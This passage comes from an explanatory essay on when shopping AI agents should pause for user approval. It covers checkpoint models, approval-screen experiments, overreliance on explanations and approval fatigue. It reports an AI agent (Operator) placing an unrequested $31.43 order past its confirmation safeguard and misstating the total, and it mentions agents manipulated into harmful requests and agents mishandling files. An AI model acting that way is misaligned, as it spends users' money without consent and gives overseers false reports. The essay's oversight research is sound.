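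Using a single value of p for every purchase would be misleading, because success rates varied by model and task. The best models passed 82.2% of their runs and the worst 28.9%. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, names Gemini and Muse agents as the top scorers. All three attempts succeeded for 34.2% of model-task combinations. If every attempt had the same independent 57.2% chance of success, that figure would be only about 19%, so some combinations must be considerably easier than others. An agent should ask more often about the kinds of purchase it tends to get wrong. One past success is weak evidence that it can stop asking, since models often failed tasks they had already passed.

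The five models that uncovered the most hidden requirements passed 70.2% of their runs, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a run couldn't pass unless the agent had uncovered every hidden requirement. Stronger models may also be better at both asking and choosing. Still, the agent can't choose a TV to fit a budget it doesn't know. A question before the search lowers p, while an approval prompt at the end only gives the user a chance to notice the error. By the same rule, a clarifying question is worth asking if the reduction in p, multiplied by L, exceeds c.

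### A purchase that skipped its checkpoint

An agent can also fail to ask even when its maker has told it to ask. In early 2025, the columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent with its own web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator bought a dozen on Instacart for $31.43 while he was away from his computer (*I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life*, The Washington Post, 2025). The eggs cost $13.19, and the rest was a tip and fees. Fowler learned of the purchase from his credit card app.

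Even with only a 5% chance that the order was a mistake (p = 0.05) and a 50% chance that the user would catch it when asked (d = 0.5), asking about a $31.43 order would prevent an expected loss of $0.79, more than four times the cost of a 30-second question. Both probabilities were far higher in this case, because Fowler hadn't asked Operator to buy anything and would have noticed at once that it was about to place an order.

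According to OpenAI's launch announcement, quoted by Futurism, Operator was supposed to ask for approval before any significant action, including submitting an order. OpenAI had also trained it to hand control to the user when a task required payment details. That safeguard probably never triggered, because Fowler had logged in to grocery services that already had his cards on file.

The details come from Fowler alone, since the AI Incident Database's entry on the purchase, *Incident 1028*, relies on his report. But OpenAI confirmed the main point when it told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous cases.

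Even an approval prompt might not have shown Fowler the right price. Operator reported a total of $19.68, almost $12 less than Instacart charged, and the prompt might have used the same figure.

OpenAI has since replaced Operator with an agent mode in ChatGPT, which asks permission before making a purchase, AARP reports. Meanwhile, paying through ChatGPT has become easier. In December 2025, OpenAI introduced an Instacart app that let users fill a basket and check out without leaving the chat (OpenAI, 2025). In June 2026, Visa built its payment network into ChatGPT so the agent could buy from potentially any merchant that accepts Visa, according to Fortune (2026).

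If the model itself has to recognize that it is about to buy something and stop, it can fail as Operator did. A payment system can make the checkpoint more dependable by refusing any charge the user hasn't approved, as AP2 does for purchases made with the user present.

### Where to pause in a long task

A purchase can take dozens of steps, and an early error can make later steps wrong. PYMNTS's *Commerce Test Shows Where AI Agents Break Down* describes an Alibaba.com test of 13 models on 107 merchant tasks. The best model finished 61.7% of them, and the agents had the most trouble with tasks that required tracking information across many steps. The agent may have to redo most of the work if the user checks only at the end, but a user who checks every step might as well do the task themselves.

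In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) looked for the schedule of user checks that takes the least time. They first watched eight people use existing agents for five tasks, including filling a grocery basket with pizza ingredients and booking a trip. In the travel task, one agent's activity list read "click July 4th" while the screenshot showed July 9th selected.

Most participants first checked whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they diagnosed the problem by going through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. They then corrected it by telling the agent what to change, and the agent redid everything from that step onwards. Participants reached diagnosis in 35 of the 40 trials and correction in 33.

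The model puts a time on each part of this cycle. Let qₘ be the probability that the agent performs step m correctly, given that the earlier steps were correct. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next checkpoint comes after step j. With the same times for every step, the expected time to finish the task is

T[i, j] = t_confirm + P(i, j) · V(j) + Σₘ F(i, m) · [(m − i) · t_diagnose + t_correct + (j − m + 1) · t_redo + V(m − 1)]

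where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. P(i, j) is the probability that all of these steps are correct, which is the product of their q values. F(i, m) is the probability that m is the first wrong step. V(k) is the lowest expected time from step k to the end, given the best choice of later checkpoints.

The first term is the time the check takes. If everything is right, the task continues from step j, which gives the second term. If step m is the first wrong one, the user inspects m − i steps to find it and explains the correction. The agent then redoes j − m + 1 steps, and the user has verified the work only up to step m − 1.

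Since V depends on later steps, the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. Zhou and colleagues give a five-step example with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, diagnosing and redoing each take one unit of time. The example leaves out t_correct because the user has to correct every error wherever the checkpoints are.

After a successful check at step 5 the task is finished, so V(5) = 0. From step 4, the only possible checkpoint is at step 5:

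V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)), so V(4) ≈ 1.53

V(4) appears on both sides because a wrong fifth step sends the user back to step 4. From step 3, the agent can pause after step 4 or carry on to step 5. If it carries on, step 4 is the first wrong step with probability 0.15, and step 5 with probability 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275:

T[3, 5] = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 2 + V(3)) + 0.1275 × (2 + 1 + V(4)) ≈ 2.39

If it pauses after step 4 instead:

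T[3, 4] = 1 + 0.85 × V(4) + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(3)) ≈ 2.96

V(3) is the smaller of the two values, 2.39, so the agent should continue to step 5. A check after step 4 adds a full unit to the total, has only a 15% chance of finding an error, and doesn't remove the need for a check at the end. We can then repeat the calculation for step 2 and so on back to the start.

The best schedule has fewer checkpoints when confirmation takes longer, when diagnosing errors or redoing steps is faster, and when the agent is more reliable. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule has a checkpoint after nearly every step if the agent gets at most 70% of steps right. At 99%, only the final check remains, although the agent still completes the whole task correctly only about 85% of the time.

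### Evidence from 48 users

In an experiment with 48 people from a university community, Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with a single check at the end. They used a simulated agent so that they could control its speed and errors. The agent filled shopping baskets, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. One of its errors in the shopping tasks was failing to replace an item that was out of stock.

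With intermediate checkpoints instead of a single check at the end, average completion time fell 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and shopping tasks took 17.44% less time. Each check also took 38% less time, since people had fewer steps to go through. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checkpoints and seven preferred the single check. Most didn't find the interruptions disruptive.

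Almost all of the time saved by intermediate checkpoints was in tasks where the error came early. The checkpoints reduced completion time by about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% for late errors.

The average saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because all six trials in each participant's comparison contained an error. The experimenters included a seventh trial without one so that people wouldn't expect a mistake every time. When the agent makes no mistake, the extra checkpoints only take up time. If they add about 12 seconds to such a run, roughly what they added for late errors, the schedule saves time on average only if the agent makes a mistake in at least a quarter of its runs.

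The agent's own work took up 78% of the measured time, confirmation 13% and diagnosis 9%. Participants had to wait while the agent worked, so when it redid a step, they lost as much time as the step took. Someone who leaves an agent to assemble the groceries during dinner loses little when it redoes a step, but an extra checkpoint interrupts the meal. The model can represent this case with a low t_redo, which produces fewer checkpoints.

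Designers may not need to solve the equations. Zhou and colleagues also simulated schedules with randomly placed checkpoints. The best of these had as many checkpoints as the model's schedule and took only slightly longer. For these tasks, placing checkpoints optimally added little benefit beyond choosing a sensible number of them. The experiment didn't compare the model with checkpoints a designer had placed by hand, such as one after the dates and one before payment.

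### Where shopping doesn't fit the model

The model assumes that a result is clearly right or wrong, but shopping results often aren't. Zhou and colleagues found that in two hotel trials, participants failed to identify an existing error because it was unclear what counted as one. The agent sometimes chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, which some travellers would have wanted. At a checkpoint like this, the agent would do better to ask which of the two hotels the user prefers than whether its choice is correct.

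The equations also assume that every check reveals an error if there is one (d = 1 in the rule for asking). Someone who glances at a booking and doesn't notice that the month is wrong will let the agent continue as if the earlier steps were correct. The model then treats those steps as verified and doesn't return to them.

Another assumption is that errors spread to later steps. This fits the hotel booking well, since a wrong date in the first search makes every later price comparison useless. Checking the dates, city and number of guests early takes a few seconds and can prevent a wasted search. The assumption fits the groceries less well, because choosing the wrong pasta does not affect the milk. The user can correct the pasta just as easily at the end, so there is little reason to interrupt them while the agent fills the basket.

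Finally, the model assumes a user who doesn't know the task well and has to review it from the beginning. But someone who orders mostly the same groceries every week can go straight to the items that changed.

Users' preferences are only a partial guide to when the agent should ask. One participant wanted frequent checks for a complex task like trip planning, but only a final check for adding groceries to a cart. Many others also considered the shopping task trivial and expected few checkpoints, but the agent often failed at it, and the errors frustrated them. A designer who uses the error rate to decide how often the agent asks will sometimes interrupt people more than they think necessary.

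### Payment needs its own rule

The model minimizes the time to a correct result and assumes the agent can fix any error by redoing the step. If payment is the last step and the only check comes after it, the user learns that the room is booked for the wrong weekend only after paying. Redoing the step then means buying a second room for $400, which equals 20 hours of the user's time at $20 an hour. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They suggest including money and risk in the cost of redoing a step, and requiring checkpoints before high-stakes actions regardless of how accurate the agent seems.

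A purchasing agent can use the schedule to decide when to pause during the search, and the condition p × d × L > c to decide whether to pause before payment. The hotel booking easily meets this condition, so the agent should always ask before paying for it.

The user can check all of the grocery order or only part of it. Suppose 25 of the 30 items repeat last week's order and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, while the other five are substitutes and each has a 10% chance. A wrong item still costs $4, and the user catches half of the errors.

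| Check before payment | Expected loss prevented | Time | Cost of attention | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 items | $1.50 | 5 minutes | $1.67 | −$0.17 |
| Five substitutes, in one message | $1.00 | 70 seconds | $0.39 | $0.61 |

Checking everything prevents more errors but costs more than it saves. A short question about the substitutes is worthwhile, and the spending limit in the mandate can handle the occasional large error elsewhere.

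### How EU payment law sets its thresholds

European payment law already requires stricter checks for larger and riskier payments. The EU's second Payment Services Directive normally requires strong customer authentication for online payments, which means customers must prove their identity with two independent elements, such as a phone and a fingerprint. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 lets payment providers skip this step in certain cases, such as some small or low-risk payments.

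One exemption covers remote payments of up to €30. So that small payments don't add up, the provider can use it only while the customer's earlier payments since the last authentication total no more than €100 or, if the provider counts payments instead, number no more than five.

Larger payments can qualify if the provider's analysis finds a low risk and its overall fraud rate is low enough. The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent payments as a share of all payments of that type. Multiplying it by the largest exempt payment gives a rough expected loss, comparable to p × L in the rule for asking:

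| Largest exempt card payment | Highest permitted fraud rate | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €0.13 |
| €250 | 0.06% | €0.15 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €0.05 |

The regulation thus allows an expected loss of between 5 and 15 cents on the largest payment in each band. If the groceries cost €90 and the hotel €400, neither would count as a small payment. A provider with a fraud rate of 0.05% could exempt the groceries but not the hotel. The customer could also ask their bank to add the supermarket to a list of trusted payees. The exemption for recurring payments wouldn't help, because it requires the same amount each time, and a weekly grocery bill varies.

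These thresholds will eventually change. In November 2025, the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on a Payment Services Regulation to replace the directive's rules. The agreement provides for a transition period and new technical standards, and the 2018 thresholds remain in force until those standards apply.

Payment authentication and a purchasing agent's checkpoints address different risks. Authentication is meant to establish that the account holder authorized the payment, and for an online purchase it is tied to the amount and the payee. Like a card's spending limit, it doesn't catch a booking for the wrong weekend.

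The amounts would also be far too high to copy directly for agents. At a fraud rate of 0.13%, the expected loss on a €100 payment is 13 cents. If an agent gets 5% of purchases wrong and the user can't recover the money, the expected loss reaches 13 cents on a payment of just €2.60. The counters would suit agents better, and they work much like AP2's running total. If an agent may spend up to $30 per order without asking, but must ask before its unapproved purchases exceed $100 in total, the user will see a prompt at the fourth $30 order.

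## Designing what the user sees before a purchase

The rule for asking depends on d, the chance that the user catches a wrong purchase when the agent asks about it. In most of the examples so far, d was assumed to be one half. In practice, d varies with what the approval prompt shows, since a user can't object to a date or cancellation term that isn't on the screen.

### Two screens for one hotel booking

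Suppose the agent has found a non-refundable double room for $400, at the right hotel and on the right dates. Under the user's mandate, the agent may book a non-refundable room only if every refundable room costs more than $400. But early in the search, the agent set a filter to show only prepaid rooms, which hid a $390 refundable room that guests pay for on arrival.

Each detail of the booking is acceptable by itself, so the user can spot the mistake only by connecting the booking with the filter. Here are two prompts the agent could show:

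| | Poor screen | Good screen |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | Missing | "Non-refundable only if every refundable room costs more than $400" |
| Item | "Harbour Hotel, 2 nights" | Double room with private bathroom, Harbour Hotel, Friday 13 to Sunday 15 November 2026 |
| Seller | Missing | The hotel's own website |
| Total | "$348 plus taxes and fees" | $400 charged today, including $52 in taxes and fees |
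| Terms | "Conditions apply" | No refund; cancelling or changing the dates loses the full $400 |
| Effect of earlier choices | "Best match for your request" | "The search left out 14 rooms payable on arrival. Nobody has checked whether any of them is refundable for $400 or less." |
| Evidence | None | The search filter and the seller's cancellation clause, which open on the same screen |
| Buttons | "Continue", "Not now" | "Pay $400, no refund", "Search the other rooms", "Don't book" |

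A user can respond to the poor screen in a few seconds and would probably approve the booking. The good screen gives them a reason to search the other rooms before approving it.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cumulative authorization failure" for a mistake in which an action that looks permitted on its own completes a course of action the user has ruled out. The paper proposes that an approval screen should quote the user's original restriction, identify the exact action, state its combined effect with the earlier steps, and link every claim to evidence.

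The screen should quote the user's restriction, because the user may have written it days earlier and remember only the price limit. The details of the action should come from a record of what the software will send to the seller, because the agent's summary can be wrong, as Operator's total for the eggs was. If the price or dates change after the user approves them, the system should ask for approval again, which AP2's hash can trigger.

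These principles were meant for agents that handle email, documents and procurement. A shopper also needs to see the seller, the total cost and the refund terms, because these determine how much a wrong purchase would cost and whether the shopper could get the money back.

### Tracing a booking back to earlier choices

The statement about the 14 missing rooms is the hardest part of the good screen to produce, because an agent that didn't notice the problem with its filter won't mention it in a summary. Hossain and colleagues therefore use separate software that records each of the agent's actions without relying on the agent's description of them.

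This software also records where everything came from. When the agent makes a new item z′ out of earlier items z₁ to zₖ, the record L(z′) of its origins keeps at least all of theirs:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

In the hotel example, the record for the search results includes the filter. The shortlist inherits it from the results, and the booking inherits it from the shortlist, so the software can still show the filter next to the booking a dozen steps later. The rule is deliberately broad, so a filter stays in the record even if it made no difference to the outcome.

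Before the agent pays, the software compares the combined effect with the user's restrictions and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown. The hotel booking is unknown because the record shows that the agent excluded some rooms but doesn't include their prices. The separate "unknown" category prevents the screen from showing an action as allowed when evidence is missing.

### An experiment with four approval screens

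Hossain and colleagues tested their screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces to decide on 12 requests from an agent, six of which they should have refused. This gave 960 decisions. The bad requests came from agents that someone had deliberately misled, but a reviewer has much the same problem when an agent uses a filter incorrectly by mistake.

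The main measure was the unsafe approval rate, the share of actions that people should have refused but approved.

| Interface | What people saw | Unsafe approval rate | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | Also the precise details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | Also the user's restriction and every earlier event, in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
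| Consent Ledger | The same facts as the log, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Going from the conventional prompt to the full log cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points, and organizing the same facts cut them by another 8.3. Approvals of good requests also fell by about 6 points across the four interfaces as the screens became more detailed, so some of the gain may reflect greater caution in general. But unsafe approvals fell by about 31 points, which suggests that people also became better at telling good requests from unsafe ones.

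The benefit of organizing the facts is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. They did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory. The evidence that the ledger saves time is a little stronger. Decisions took about 5.4 seconds less than with the log, although the interval barely excludes zero. People found the ledger and the log about equally demanding, and both much more demanding than the conventional prompt.

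The ledger didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each interface. A single sentence may be too short to explain how a filter affected a shortlist, which affected a price comparison, which led to the booking. Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation for these cases.

The experiment also made the reviewers' task easier in two ways. First, half of the requests were bad, so reviewers had good reason to stay alert. With a purchasing agent that is usually right, they would probably get used to approving and miss more. Second, every statement on the ledger screen was correct. Nobody has yet tested whether users would notice a wrong one, and the ledger might make them less careful by presenting a confident conclusion.

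Some statements would be wrong or missing in practice. In a separate test without human reviewers, the software flagged 107 of 120 violations, reported insufficient evidence for six and missed seven. It did much worse without the user's own restrictions, catching 30 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69 and raising 15 false alarms instead of 5 in 120 harmless cases. A general warning such as "this purchase is non-refundable" is a poor substitute for comparing the purchase with what the user asked for.

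Hossain and colleagues also let the software block any action it classified as a violation or unknown. One agent carried out 6 harmful actions in 120 runs, down from 52, and another carried out 7, down from 58, but each also completed four fewer legitimate tasks. A purchasing system could also leave such checks to software. If the booking is for 20 November and the mandate specifies the 13th, ordinary software can block the payment without prompting the user. The approval screen is more useful for questions the software can't settle, such as whether the 14 missing rooms matter.

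### What a better screen is worth

The rule for asking gives a rough value for these differences. Here, d is the share of bad requests that people refused, and f is the share of good requests that they refused. The table below combines these rates and the median times with the earlier assumptions about the two purchases and the value of the user's time.

| Interface | Bad requests refused (d) | Good requests refused (f) | Net gain from asking, hotel | Net gain from asking, grocery item |
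|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 45% | 8% | $5.74 | −$0.14 |
| Exact action | 57% | 10% | $7.40 | −$0.17 |
| Full log | 68% | 13% | $8.54 | −$0.28 |
| Consent Ledger | 76% | 14% | $9.60 | −$0.26 |

For the hotel booking, reading the full log takes 22 seconds longer than reading the conventional prompt. That time is worth $0.12 to the user, while the improved decisions are worth almost $3. The further gain from the ledger is as uncertain as its effect on unsafe approvals.

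For the grocery item, asking the user loses money with all four screens, and the detailed ones lose more. The main reason is that people in the experiment refused between 8% and 14% of good requests, far more than the 2% assumed earlier for groceries. They were probably more suspicious than an ordinary shopper because they had seen so many bad requests, so the exact losses are not reliable. Even so, a single short message about all the substitutes suits such small sums better than a copy of the hotel screen for each one.

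### Acting for the user, with a preview

An approval screen interrupts the purchase, but an agent can also describe what it is doing as it works. *When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026), a laboratory study led by the University of Patras, tested this with a chat assistant in a mock online shop. The analysis covered 72 people, who each did three short shopping tasks while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

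The experiment had a 2 × 2 design. In some tasks the assistant only recommended products, and in others it filled the cart, applied coupons and chose the shipping. Participants could undo or edit anything it did. Half of them saw only brief statements of its actions. The others also saw a preview of each action and a short reason for it, such as the product's price, rating or delivery date.

With the brief statements, having the assistant act saved about 26 seconds on tasks that otherwise took about three minutes. It also made people more uneasy and reduced their trust by 0.35 points and their perceived control by 0.61 points, on scales described as running from 1 to 5. Their odds of overriding one of the assistant's choices were about three times as high (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 6.9).

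The preview with reasons removed the loss of trust and control. Based on the sum of the model's coefficients, people who saw the preview trusted the assistant about 0.6 points more when it acted than when it only recommended, and felt about equally in control in both cases. They were still more uneasy when it acted. The preview had no reliable effect on how likely they were to override the assistant.

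The study can't show that the preview improves oversight, even though trust was higher with it. The study included no planted errors for people to find, so nobody knows whether the extra trust was justified. Overrides don't measure errors caught either, because someone may replace a good product with one they like better. Part of the threefold increase may also come from the definition of an override, because a shopper can easily undo something the assistant has put in the cart, while a recommendation they ignore never gets there and leaves nothing to undo.

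Eye tracking showed that, with the preview, people looked at the chat for longer, especially when the assistant acted, and looked at the updated cart or controls about a third of a second sooner after each action. When the assistant acted, they also switched less often between the chat and the controls. *When Interfaces "Act for You"* interprets this as more efficient checking, but it is equally plausible that people were reading the assistant's account and relying on it instead of inspecting the result.

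The sizes of the trust and control effects call for some caution. The paper reports an average perceived transparency of 5.176 on a five-point scale, so it must have misreported the rating, the scale or both. The 26 seconds saved are worth $0.14 at $20 an hour. The tasks also ended at a review page with no payment, and the paper limits its conclusions to low-stakes purchases that people can reverse, so the results are more relevant to filling a grocery basket than to paying for a non-refundable room.

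### Explanations and the cost of checking

Earlier experiments had repeatedly failed to find that explanations help people notice when an AI system is wrong, a benefit many designers expect. To account for this, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. An explanation that takes as much effort to verify as doing the task alone doesn't change this balance, so overreliance continues, meaning people still accept the system's output when it is wrong.

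In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted a route to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, where solving the maze alone took the most effort, but made no reliable difference in small and medium ones. Presenting the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") led to more overreliance than highlighting it, since people had to trace the directions themselves. In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants in that group accepted a wrong answer. People accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than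 when they earned one cent.

Suppose a user believes that the agent gets one hotel booking in 1,000 wrong and that checking would reveal any error. On a $400 room, the check is worth about $0.40 to them, or 72 seconds if they value their time at $20 an hour. They would read two lines about cancellation on the approval screen, but wouldn't spend three minutes looking for the terms on the hotel's website. For a $4 substitute, the check is worth less than one second. A user who underestimates the agent's error rate will check too little, even if they weigh their time against the money at risk sensibly.

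The maze also shows that an explanation can help when it makes errors visible, since a wrong answer there produced a visibly wrong route. An explanation like "good value in a central location" doesn't do this, because an agent can write it about almost any hotel. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) uses the term "verifiability" for whether a justification helps people judge if an answer is correct. For a hotel booking, the dates on the seller's checkout page are verifiable in this sense when they appear next to the dates in the mandate, because the user can see the mismatch if the agent has picked the wrong weekend.

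### Testing explanations against evidence

Later experiments with language models support the distinction between explanations and evidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. When the answers came with neither explanations nor sources, people agreed with 78.2% of the wrong ones. Adding an explanation raised this to 82.8%, while adding links to sources instead lowered it to 68.2%. With both, the figure was 76.9%, so the explanation cancelled most of the benefit of the sources.

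These rates are high partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Participants also opened at least one link in only 22% to 28% of the cases where links were available, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. Those who opened a link were right more often but took about twice as long.

People look at evidence more when it is easier to reach. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people assess an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. A click revealed the evidence in the same window, and 64% of participants opened both available documents for every claim. This study and the earlier one used different tasks, so the layout may not explain the whole difference. But a designer who puts the hotel's cancellation clause behind a link to another website should expect many users never to read it.

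Warren and colleagues also found that explanations led people to check less of the evidence. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened all of it, compared with 55% to 57% with one. The explanations didn't measurably change how often people relied on the AI's verdicts, perhaps because the evidence was still close at hand.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared explanations with quoted passages. They asked 162 people to check facts that an AI system had extracted from articles. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an AI-written explanation of why the answer was supposedly correct. About 30% of the AI's answers were wrong.

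| Support | Time per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 71.5% | about 26% |
| Quoted passages | 33.0 s | 64.7% | about 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 s | 86.5% | about 60% |

The last column follows from the reported acceptance and accuracy rates. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, because people with an explanation also accepted nearly all the correct answers. The same problem would be hard to notice with a purchasing agent that is usually right. Its users would be right most of the time if they approved everything, and would find out how little they were checking only when the agent made a mistake.

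People were quickest with the AI explanation but also worst at finding errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account needs careful reading because an explanation can be quick to read without making the facts easier to check, and a persuasive one can convince people that they no longer need to check. A quoted passage at least lets them compare the answer with something the agent didn't write.

### Choosing what to quote

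A designer still has to decide which passages to show. Irons and colleagues found that the type of support mattered little for simple facts, such as a location. For answers that combined several pieces of information, people were more accurate with the full article than with an AI explanation, and quoted passages seemed to fall in between. The hotel's dates and price are simple facts that the screen can quote directly. Its cancellation terms may be spread across the rate description, the deposit rules and the booking site's conditions. The screen should quote the clause that determines whether the user gets a refund, and let the user open the full text without leaving the page.

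In the grocery order, the agent needs evidence that a product is nut-free more than it needs evidence for its choice of pasta. A product title that doesn't mention nuts isn't evidence that the product is nut-free. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes a shopping agent with a safeguard for such cases. A second, cheaper model reads only the shopper's stated concern and the product information, not the instruction to complete the purchase. It checks for positive evidence that the product meets the concern. Without such evidence, the agent may at most ask the user to confirm.

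The second model can also be wrong, so the confirmation message should show the ingredient list. For a substitute muesli, it could quote the ingredients and the allergy warning and put "no nuts this week" above them. If the shop provides no ingredient list, the message should state that it is missing and offer to leave the muesli out. The other 29 items need less detail. The screen can show the 25 repeated products as a single expandable line, list the substitutes with their price differences, and give the new total next to last week's. Comparing the totals shows the combined effect of small changes. Five substitutes that each cost $1 more may all be within the mandate, but together they add $5 to a $90 order.

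## Keeping approvals from becoming automatic

A clear approval screen helps only if the user reads it, and people tend to read a prompt less carefully the more often they have seen it. Psychologists call this habituation, and it is one of the main causes of approval fatigue. Someone who has approved forty grocery prompts without finding a mistake may tap "Approve" out of habit when the next prompt is for a $400 hotel room on the wrong weekend.

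### Habituation to security warnings

Much of the research on habituation to prompts predates today's AI agents and concerns security warnings and consent dialogs, windows that prompt people to accept a risk or a set of terms.

In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it. They seemed to have picked up the habit from other dialogs, so even a purchasing agent's first prompt may get little attention if it looks like a cookie banner.

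Warnings can still work. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million browser warnings shown in ordinary use. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about faulty security certificates. But they continued past about 70% of Chrome's certificate warnings. Repetition may partly explain the difference, since Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on the next visit.

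Later experiments measured habituation directly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues) used brain imaging and found that visual processing dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains that people form a mental model of a warning when they first see it. If a later warning looks similar, they unconsciously rely on the model and pay less attention to the screen, so they can miss new text in a familiar layout. In one experiment it summarizes, people saw the same dialog many times in quick succession, and only 14% immediately noticed when its contents changed.

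Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students, who installed and ranked apps on their own phones every weekday. Before each download, the app store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card, and the students had to pass a quiz on these four before starting. They saw about five permission screens a day, and more than a third of these included a risky permission.

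Students who always saw the same design refused 87% of the risky apps at the start but only 55% after three weeks. For students who saw varying colours, symbols and animations, the rate fell from 87% to 76%. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that a student would refuse the next risky app, though this estimate is imprecise.

Learned carelessness may explain part of the decline, because nothing bad happened to the students who installed a risky app. A lack of risky apps can't explain it, since the students came across them every day.

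### Approval fatigue with an AI agent

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives detailed figures on approvals in everyday use of Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

A perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of the commands if only 3% deserved a refusal, so the figure doesn't prove that people were careless. Plans also give people more to disagree with, since a user may want the work done differently even when the plan is safe. Still, the difference suggests that people who click through small requests will engage with a larger one.

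To test attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated reviewer, a separate AI system that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

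Anthropic also reports how often only one of them caught the command, so it is possible to work out the rest:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue probably explains at least part of the testers' decline. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who approve prompts without reading them get through more prompts in a session, which could lower the late rate even if nobody's attention declined.

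The study also calls for caution because Anthropic published it to support making its own automated reviewer the default, and the testers had no code or money of their own at risk. A dangerous command is also a different kind of mistake from an unsuitable hotel room. A shopper about to lose $400 might be more careful than a tester, but might also find the mistake harder to recognize. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would extend automated review to most Claude apps, although the August figures come only from Claude Code.

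Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. This is weaker evidence than the tester study because an AI model graded the harm and users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

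If shoppers were no more attentive than the testers, an approval prompt for the hotel would do little. With a 5% chance of a wrong booking, the expected loss is $20, and a user who catches 13.6% of mistakes would reduce it only to about $17.

### When people turn the prompts off

Frequent prompts can also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

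*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the agent's actions had been approved automatically, and in 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt didn't tell the user enough about what the command would do. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often automatic approval goes wrong. They do show why the number of prompts is a poor measure of safety, since a strict agent that asks thirty questions per grocery order may end up with no oversight if the user responds by choosing "always allow".

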